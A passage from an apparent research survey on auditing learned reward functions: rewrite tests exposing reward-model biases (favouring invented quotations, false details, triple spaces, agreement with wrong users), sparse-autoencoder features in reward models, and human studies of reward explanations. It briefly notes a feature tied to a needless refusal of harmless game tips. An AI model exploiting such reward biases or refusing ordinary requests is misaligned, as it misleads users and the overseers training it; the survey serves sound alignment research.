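These tests assume that a rewrite changes one behaviour and little else. Another of He and colleagues' examples shows how hard that is to achieve. The prompt was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed behaviour was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored answer was muddled and suggested that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0, but the addition also clearly corrected a confused answer. For the higher-scored answer, the rewriter mostly reordered the same facts, and the reward fell from 7.1 to 5.8. The second change is probably the better estimate of how much directness affects the reward.

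A rewriter may also change an answer's style in other ways. *RATE*, a method published in 2025, corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a friendly answer has a reward of 2.0, friendliness contributes 0.3 of that, and the rewriter's polish adds 0.4. Removing the friendliness gives 2.0 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.1, so friendliness seems to lower the reward. If the rewriter then puts the friendliness back, the reward is 2.4. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct difference of 0.3, if the second rewrite adds no further polish.

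The two-way test from He and colleagues also offers some protection. Polish makes it easier to raise the worse answer's reward but harder to lower the better answer's reward, so polish alone can't make a behaviour pass both tests.

To find faults in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues generated behaviours for 50 pairs and kept those that seemed unrelated to quality. They arrived at six patterns:

- padding an answer with repetition
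- using more polished language
- repeating the user's own context
- adding neighbouring topics
- sounding more definite
- quoting precise levels of uncertainty

They then wrote these patterns into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But an equal amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points are due to the discovered patterns.

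### Finding faults that the examples don't show

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for faults in a reward model by revising hypotheses over several rounds. A language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and proposes attributes that might raise the reward. Other models rewrite answers with and without each attribute, and a language model then proposes variations on the best candidates.

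For an attribute A, the method measures the average change in reward, R(A), and the share of pairs in which a separate language model prefers the version with the attribute, J(A). An attribute counts as a bias if:

$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

The reward model gives a higher score to something that the other model rates as worse. The method needs only the reward model's scores, unlike sparse autoencoders, which work on a network's internal activity.

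They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, with prompts on 20 topics. Seven topics produced 17 candidates, and ten of these held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions. It emerged over four rounds:

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 |
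| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 |
| 3 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

The search began with a typo in one sampled answer. The first two attributes hypothesized to raise the reward lowered it instead, but variations on them led to one that raised it. Someone who read only the highest-scoring answers would have had no reason to consider spacing.

The reward model also had a more worrying bias. When users asked about events that had never happened, it favored answers with an invented quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem and tested false details in general. These raised the reward by 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a 92% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judging model preferred the answers with false details only 16% of the time. The first principle that a search finds may therefore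 be a special case of a more useful one.

Principles may also need conditions. Skywork-V2-8B showed no clear preference for lists on a broad mix of prompts, but strongly favored them on requests for how-to guides. A principle saying that lists raise the reward would therefore need to specify that it applies to how-to guides.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) also search for failures without a preset list, using the reward model to guide the search. The search produces answers that the model scores wrongly, but someone still has to work out what those answers have in common.

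Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model to see what their search might miss. The first round of proposals found a bias most reliably when some of the sampled answers had the attribute and others lacked it. If every answer used lists, or none did, the language model had no contrast to work from. Later rounds can go beyond the samples, as they did with triple spaces. But a fault found this way may never affect a chatbot, because training reinforces what a language model already produces at least occasionally, and it may never put three spaces between every word.

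## Can features inside a language reward model be named from examples?

Rewriting an answer can show that a behaviour changes the reward, but not how the model gets from the answer to the reward. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look at those intermediate steps. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of a few thousand numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable thing. The features come without names, so people, or more often other language models, name them by reading texts that activate them.

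### A reward that is a sum of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder into the reward model itself and called the design SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on general web text, at the middle layer of a Llama language model, so that a small set of active features was enough to rebuild the original list of numbers. They then removed all the later layers and gave each feature a single weight. If x is the middle layer's list of numbers for the last token of an answer, the feature activations z and the reward r are:

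$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

W and b come from training the autoencoder. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once. The weight of feature i, wᵢ, is the same for every answer, unlike Zhang and Kashima's state weights, which vary from state to state.

The table shows the reward calculation for an answer with three active features. The feature names and weights come from SARM, but the activations are invented.

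| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and support | 1,000 | 0.000360 | 0.360 |
| Ethical considerations | 500 | 0.000706 | 0.353 |
| Derogatory and offensive | 200 | −0.000828 | −0.166 |
| Total | | | 0.547 |

Without the derogatory feature, the reward would be 0.713. This calculation is exact because the reward is the sum of the feature terms. A real answer can have 192 such terms, though, and a feature with a large weight has little effect if its activation is small.

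This structure doesn't seem to make the reward model worse. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the largest version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with about 8 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with random numbers, the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features help the model judge answers, whether or not anyone has named them correctly.

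### How a feature gets its name

To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished reward model on preference data it had not trained on and collected texts that activated each feature. They then used GPT-4o to describe what each feature's texts had in common and rate how consistent the pattern was. They were right to wait until after preference training, which leaves the encoder fixed but changes the layers that feed it, so a feature may come to respond to different texts.

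The feature called "Guidance and support" shows how loosely a name can fit its examples. GPT-4o described a consistent theme of guidance, support and information, "with a few examples slightly deviating from this pattern". Of the three examples the paper prints, one is a friendly sign-off, another offers further help, and the third explains how narrative techniques can make a story about oppression more engaging. The name "ends on a friendly note" would fit the first two just as well, and neither name quite fits the third.

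Other features have overlapping examples. An almost identical offer of further help appears under "Ethical considerations", and the same sentence about reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". One text can activate many features, so the overlap isn't necessarily a mistake. But a text that activates two features can't show which name belongs to which feature.

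Names like "General advice" are also very broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to describe features, grades descriptions more strictly. Vague descriptions score lower, and those that name only the topic of a sentence get no credit.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose, while other rewards hardly changed. This is a convenient way to adjust a reward model, but it is weak evidence that the feature is named correctly, because they had selected the feature for being more active on the preferred answers to such prompts. Under the reward formula, changing a feature's weight affects only the answers that activate it.

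### Safety features chosen by contrast

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a reward model's internal activity without changing the model. This works for existing reward models, but the features don't add up to the reward, because the model's later layers process that activity further.

Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, too many to read about. To find the ones related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred answers in a safety dataset (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and compared the totals:

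$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting high scores by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02.

GPT-4o then read examples for the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5. In a check on 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. However, the people and GPT-4o read the same examples, so they could agree and still be wrong about texts they hadn't seen.

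The ratings also don't show whether a feature responds to unsafe content or to refusals, because the scale gives both a 5. The top-ranked feature's score of 0.59 means it is more active on preferred answers. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, which this reward model should penalize. The feature may respond to harmful topics in general, including in answers that refuse to help with them.

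Another feature has the opposite mismatch. It is named "harmful or unsafe content" and is more active on rejected answers, but GPT-4o and a human both described its texts as about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a backstabbing move in a video game. "Needless caution" might be a better name.

### Testing the features by changing the training data

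Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by damaging the training data on purpose. They used the features to find the pairs in which the preferred answer was most clearly the safer one, swapped the labels of those pairs, and trained a new reward model. The table shows benchmark scores for the smaller of two models after they swapped 5% of the labels, with pairs chosen in different ways:

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety | Ordinary chat |
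|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Choosing pairs by the features did the most damage to safety without harming ordinary chat. In the opposite experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest. The safety score rose to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after random removal.

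As a group, then, the 32 features pick out pairs that matter for safety. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the individual names are correct, because the ranking uses only the features' activations and the signs of their scores. Swapping the names of two features would not change any result.

They also multiplied the activation of one feature by five. GPT-4o had described this feature as covering refusals and the discouragement of violence and hate speech. The change raised the reward of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. Multiplying by five adds four times the original activation, so if the effect is proportional, the feature normally adds about 0.26 to the reward of the safety answers. This is good evidence that the feature raises the reward, though from few examples. The small effect on chat mostly shows that the feature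 is seldom active there, because multiplying an activation of zero changes nothing.

### Nearly as good with random directions

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses features to build a lightweight reward model. For each feature, the method calculates the percentage of preferred answers on which it is active and subtracts the percentage for rejected answers. It keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal activity, and a small network computes the reward from how far an answer's activity extends along these 256 directions.

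With selected features from a 9-billion-parameter language model, the method picked the better answer 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% of the time on three datasets. With random directions, accuracy was 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Selecting features added only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so most of the accuracy evidently doesn't depend on directions that people can name.

In the paper, four of the ten most prominent features for the truthfulness dataset had existing labels directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. The connection is clear for "WRONG, untrue remarks" but less obvious for "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

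### One neuron with three meanings

Texts that strongly activate a part of a network can share a clear pattern that the part doesn't represent. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before sparse autoencoders were commonly used on language models. They ran sentences from several sources through BERT, an early language model, and read the ones that most activated neuron 221.

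The neuron's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out or handing over objects, such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who had looked at only one source would have formed a confident and probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

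This neuron was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four sources. They also had pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets of sentences furthest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among a direction's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction for anything in particular.

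Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and sentences from each source occupy their own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction within one region are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. The researchers recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

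Sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful directions than single neurons, so the problem may be smaller for them. But SARM's feature names all come from one dataset, and SAFER's come from two safety datasets. In safety data, a feature that responds to any apology could easily look like a feature for refusing dangerous requests.

### Weak activations and missed texts

A feature's name usually comes from its strongest activations, but its weaker ones can mean something else. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as common and gives two examples from a model that sorts news stories. The strongest activations of one feature concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones relate to international conflict more broadly. Another feature seems at first to represent the Space Shuttle, but some of its weaker activations have nothing to do with spacecraft.

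Weak activations matter for a reward because there can be many of them. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on 20 answers and averages 1 on another 1,000. The strong activations add up to 200 and the weak ones to 1,000. Since the feature's weight is the same for every activation, 83% of the reward it adds goes to answers that weren't used to name it.

A feature can also stay inactive on texts that fit its name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same properties as a feature's examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Many features with interpretable examples often failed this test, even though human readers confirmed that the new texts resembled the examples. Across seven types of autoencoder, failures became more frequent on average as the autoencoders got wider. The additional features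 in a wider autoencoder may allow more specific names, but the names become less reliable for predicting when a feature will be active.

These studies did not use reward models. SARM's design could add to the problem, because TopK always keeps only the 192 strongest features. A feature that is active on a short, simple answer can drop to zero on a richer one that activates other features more strongly.

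### Starting from the name

Fein and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with a named property and look for it inside a reward model. For uncertainty, they take the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then remove the part of the activity h that lies along p:

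$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If h is (3, 1) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then p · h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along p. The rest of the reward model then computes the reward from h′.

The correction worked well for some biases. Before it, expressing uncertainty in the correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6 percentage points; afterwards, the average loss was about zero. One model chose a short correct answer to a maths problem over a wrong one 81% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the correct answer was long. The correction raised the 56% to 76% and left the 81% almost unchanged. Bias towards answers in a certain position shrank for some models and hardly changed for others. Removing several directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

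Another test of the uncertainty direction used new material, RewardBench 2, where the correction changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, which wasn't told which answers were newly preferred, rated their expressed uncertainty at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred answers. The direction therefore has something to do with uncertainty beyond the phrase used to find it.

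Agreement with the user was much harder to correct, because the correction also reduced agreement when the user was right. On one set of questions, when a reward model could identify the right answer but the user suggested a wrong one, the correction cut how often the model favored the user's answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. When the model was wrong and the user was right, that rate fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, harmful agreement fell significantly in 12, and helpful agreement fell in 18.

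Suppose that agreeing should add 1 to the reward when the user is right and subtract 1 when the user is wrong. No single weight on an agreement feature can do this if the feature is equally active in both cases, because it then contributes the same amount to both. SARM would need separate features for the two kinds of agreement, or other features that are active on wrong answers and outweigh the agreement feature's contribution.

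Such features may not be easy to find. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on reward models' internal activity to distinguish harmful from helpful agreement. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length was much easier to detect, with a score of 0.996 for one model, and removing a single direction reduced this to 0.509. Classifiers for the writing styles of particular language models scored between 0.66 and 0.85, but removing one direction did not reliably make the styles harder to detect. A name like "agrees with the user" or "writes like Qwen" can describe a real bias even when no single feature can be switched off to remove it.

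### Two checks for a name

One way to check a feature's name is to give only the name to a person or language model and have them predict which unseen texts activate the feature. The difficulty of this test depends on the texts chosen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses examples from every quarter of the activation range, both for writing descriptions and for testing them, and takes the test examples from separate articles. The texts that don't activate the feature include hard cases in which a similar feature is active. Two language models write the descriptions, and each tests the other's.

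*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a related test for features of images. A language model uses an explanation of a feature to predict which of two new images activates it more. The explanation can consist of only the strongest examples, or also include the weakest ones and versions of the strongest with the feature turned up or down.

The results should include both texts that activate the feature but don't fit its name and texts that fit the name but don't activate the feature. A list of active examples can reveal only the first kind of error, just as a list of high-weight screens can't show how many ordinary screens also contain an enemy.

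The other check is whether the reward changes when someone alters the feature. In an ordinary reward model, this takes an experiment, such as the one where Shi and colleagues multiplied an activation by five. In SARM, the change can be read from the formula. Neither method tests whether the feature's name is right, so someone also has to edit the text, as in the tests that add and remove behaviours, and record both the activation and the reward.

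For example, adding an offer of help to an answer might raise the activation of "Guidance and support" from 0 to 1,000. This would support the name, and the feature's weight implies a gain of 0.36 in reward. If the total reward rose by only 0.05, other features must have lowered it by 0.31. Someone who measured only the total would conclude that offering help hardly matters, even though the edit had two large effects that nearly cancelled out.

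## Do people understand rewards better from examples, features or rules?

An explanation of a reward function can describe the features the reward depends on or show the behaviour the reward leads to. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) introduced this division. In the boat game, a person could read that crates raise the reward and rocks lower it, or watch the boat steer round a rock to reach a crate.

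Researchers can test understanding in the same two ways. They can ask people to rank the features by importance, or to plan the best route. For the ranking, let W be the set of pairwise comparisons it implies, with H for the person's ranking and T for the true one. For the route, let G be a route's return under the true reward:

$$\text{ranking} = \frac{|W_H \cap W_T|}{|W_H \cup W_T|}, \qquad \text{route} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{person}}}{G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{worst}}}$$

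Suppose crates matter most to the boat's reward, then rocks, then fuel, but a person ranks fuel above rocks. The person gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right, and the correct ranking and the person's ranking contain four different comparisons in total, so the ranking score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the best route earns 10, the worst −10 and the person's route 8, the route score is 18/20, or 0.9. The person can do worse on the ranking than on the route, perhaps because there were few rocks on the way. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed four such measures and found that they reflected two separate components, one for features and one for behaviour.

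### More features, more work

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanation techniques on rewards with different numbers of features. With more features, people understood less and reported a higher mental workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, though complete or nearly complete information also increased their workload. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

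*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) examined abstraction more closely. In one experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward. Participants saw a map that merged the squares into one to eight regions, then ranked features and planned a route. Such a map resembles a small reward tree, since each region is a condition with one reward.

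The researchers varied how much detail a map contained (its complexity) and how badly it predicted the rewards (its distortion). If a region contains squares worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the best single prediction is 0.4, and the average squared error is about 0.027. They analysed answers from 45 people, each of whom saw one grid with random rewards and one where the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square. The table shows the correlations:

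| | Random rewards | Steadily changing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and route score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Distortion means low fidelity, so these results support requiring fidelity in explanations that people will read. But a second experiment, with rewards for colours instead of squares, found the link only for the ranking score. Sanneman and colleagues note that the maps in this experiment were harder to read, so an explanation with high fidelity may still fail to help people plan.

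### Rules and examples for the same advice

The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, introduced earlier, compared rules and examples directly. The advice came from an imaginary system with six fixed rules, such as lowering the dose if the patient planned more than 17 minutes of exercise. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Each explanation by example included a case from each side of the boundary, so it provided more contrast than a list of high-weight states does.

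In the first experiment, 45 people without diabetes saw 18 situations and the system's advice for each. One group also got rules, another got examples, and a third got no explanation. Everyone then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and picked which of three factors had decided it.

People who had seen rules picked the deciding factor significantly more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples gave no significant advantage over no explanation. The task was fairly easy, since people without an explanation were right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

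Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. Someone who remembers that exercise matters but not where the limit is can't predict the advice for 15 minutes of exercise. Several participants said they had trouble applying the explanations to new situations. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

These conditions favored rules because the system actually followed a few simple ones. A rule fitted to a neural network is usually only an approximation, so its errors would add to people's own mistakes.

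The second experiment, with 45 other people, measured persuasion. The system's advice was now wrong a third of the time, and participants learned this from feedback during training. They then chose doses in 30 new situations while seeing the advice and, in two of the groups, an explanation. Both explanation groups followed the advice more often than the group without explanations, but neither made significantly more correct decisions. Examples seemed more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

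An explanation of a faulty reward function could have the same effect. A plausible rule or a well-chosen pair of screens may make an inspector more willing to accept the function's rewards without making them any better at spotting the wrong ones.

### Reward components and summaries of behaviour

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested features and selected states together. The researchers trained agents with a separate output for each part of the reward. In a driving game, these parts were speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the rightmost lane. A bar chart showed the agent's estimate of future reward from each part.

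After exclusions, there were 127 participants for the driving game and 159 for Pacman. Some saw the bars and others saw short videos. The researchers also varied how they chose the states, using either moments when the choice of action mattered most or a random sample of ordinary play. For each pair of reward parts, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

The bars improved accuracy in both games. Choosing important moments helped people who had no bars, but only in Pacman. Among those who did have bars, it made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped with close calls. One driving agent got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. These are the shares of correct answers for that agent:

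| | Ordinary moments | Important moments |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Bars | 44% | 55% |

Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people who watched only videos learned nothing useful about this agent's preference, even from videos of the important moments.

However, the bars show expected future reward, which depends on the game as well as on the reward function. In Pacman, a normal pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. Yet the agent trained on these values favoured normal pills, because the maze is full of them. If it expects to eat 60 normal pills and one 20-point ghost, the bars show 60 and 20. Septon and colleagues determined the agent's preference by watching it and checking its expected returns, so the correct answer in their study was normal pills. A participant could therefore score full marks and still be wrong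 about which event has the largest reward.

### Showing what would have happened

Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, tried to make videos more informative by adding a contrast. Their method, Contrastive Highlights, shows what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual. It selects the moments after which the two paths end in states whose expected returns differ most.

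The full report, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, describes two experiments with driving agents like those above. In the first, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation, with four moments for each agent:

| Explanation | Correct comparisons | Satisfaction, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary videos | 31% | 5.40 |
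| Videos with the alternative outcome | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone. In a second experiment, 49 people saw all three of the newer types, and the figures were similar, at 40%, 48% and 63%. Participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first experiment didn't have this problem.

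People who saw only bars got them for the action that the agent chose, while people who saw the combination got bars for both actions. Some of the improvement from 45% to 64% could therefore come from the extra bars. A group with both sets of bars but no video would have shown how much. Either way, contrast seems to help. The second set of bars lets people compare the expected rewards of the chosen action with those of the alternative.

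Participants did not recognize which explanation helped them. In the first experiment, the group that watched ordinary videos was the most satisfied and the least accurate, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second experiment, 53% of people ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos with alternative outcomes first.

### Confident and wrong

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked a question closer to the subject of a reward audit: what is this agent's reward? They trained Ms. Pacman agents on four reward functions, for eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, staying alive, and losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people a game screen with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Everyone answered four questions with each of four types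 of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Examples clearly worked best here. The saliency map, the explanation closest to a list of features, did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. This is consistent with the success of reward bars, because bars come with names and amounts, while a saliency map shows only where the agent is sensitive.

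People did little better with the expected rewards, although these were shown in both words and a figure. They recognized the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, since it was the only one with negative rewards. On the other three goals, they averaged about 30%. People apparently find a list of rewards hard to interpret when they don't know what earned them.

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated a description of the next action almost as easy to understand as an example video, but answered correctly about half as often with the description. Their "very confident" answers with those descriptions were less accurate than guesses.

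People also expected agents to have sensible goals. When given only a description of the next action, they chose staying alive or eating dots in 255 of 400 answers, although those goals were correct in only 200. Even with example videos, they identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life only 45% of the time. This expectation is a problem when looking for faults, because a faulty reward function may reward things that make no sense to a player.

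Some people notice when their guess lacks support. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), five people watched a fixed selection of an agent's important moments, and eight others could ask for clips that matched a description. Four of the five said it was hard to confirm or reject their ideas. Six of the eight adjusted their confidence for good reasons, such as seeing a clip that contradicted their ideas. The groups were tiny, but an inspector given a fixed list of high-weight states would also be unable to ask for examples that test a guess.

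Better understanding may not be enough for a practical decision. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw game screens altered so that the agent would act differently. The images helped them understand agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose the right agent for a task and left them dissatisfied.

### Rewards that nobody wrote down

In most of these studies, the researchers knew the reward because they had written it. Septon and colleagues could divide it into parts with familiar names, and Towers and colleagues could offer four descriptions, one of which was right. A function learned from comparisons usually produces one number with no named parts, and researchers would have to find out what it rewards before they could include a correct description among the options. People would probably understand learned rewards less well than these scores suggest.

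In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave demonstrations to correct a reward that a robot was still learning. The reward was misaligned, and one of its features was underspecified. In one condition, people were told the name of that feature. In another, they had to work it out from recordings of the robot's behaviour, and they often picked the wrong one. Demonstrations also led to better rewards when people had been told the name, provided that the learning method took into account which feature they had been attending to. Workload was similar, at 25.6 with the name and 28.3 with the recordings.

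This is good evidence for naming features, at least when the robot can identify the right one. But the participants were teaching a reward rather than predicting what an existing reward function will do.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people answered questions about their preferences, with and without explanations. Explanations improved their ratings of ease and understanding and reduced their workload. This helps people who have to answer many questions, but given the studies above, a higher rating for understanding is weak evidence that they understood more.

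### What an audit should measure

An audit of a learned reward function should find what the function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. People's confidence is the wrong measure of whether an explanation helps with this, since explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. Whether people can name the cause of a reward is a more useful measure, because a developer who knows that a flash raises the reward knows what to fix. But the true causes aren't known in advance for a learned function, so checking a named cause takes a counterfactual test. The insulin study also suggests that even naming the cause correctly may not help people predict the next case.

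People's predictions of new rewards are easy to check, because the reward function can score any state or answer. The auditor could show people two new screens and ask which gets the higher reward and by how much. Asking for the difference also avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero point. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a related test. People knew the features of a robot's reward, inferred the weights from demonstrations, and then predicted the robot's best path in new situations. However, the researchers already knew the rewards, and people can predict the right path even when they have some of the weights wrong.

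The test also has to include cases where common sense fails. Suppose a reward function agrees with a sensible player on 90 of 100 pairs of screens and makes a mistake on the other 10. Someone who ignores the explanation and answers like a sensible player scores 90%. Someone who has learned about the mistake might get 84 of the 90 ordinary pairs and 8 of the other 10 right, for a total of 92%. The totals are almost equal, but on the 10 pairs where the reward function is mistaken, the first person scores 0% and the second scores 80%.

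None of these experiments tested whether people can predict a finished learned function's rewards in this way. Wehner and colleagues did test predictions of learned rewards, but a network made the predictions, and Zhang and Kashima interpreted the BeamRider screens themselves. A direct comparison could give separate groups the high-weight screens, a list of feature effects, a small reward tree or no explanation, then ask them all about the same new pairs. The group without an explanation is essential because people who know the game will guess many of the rewards correctly.
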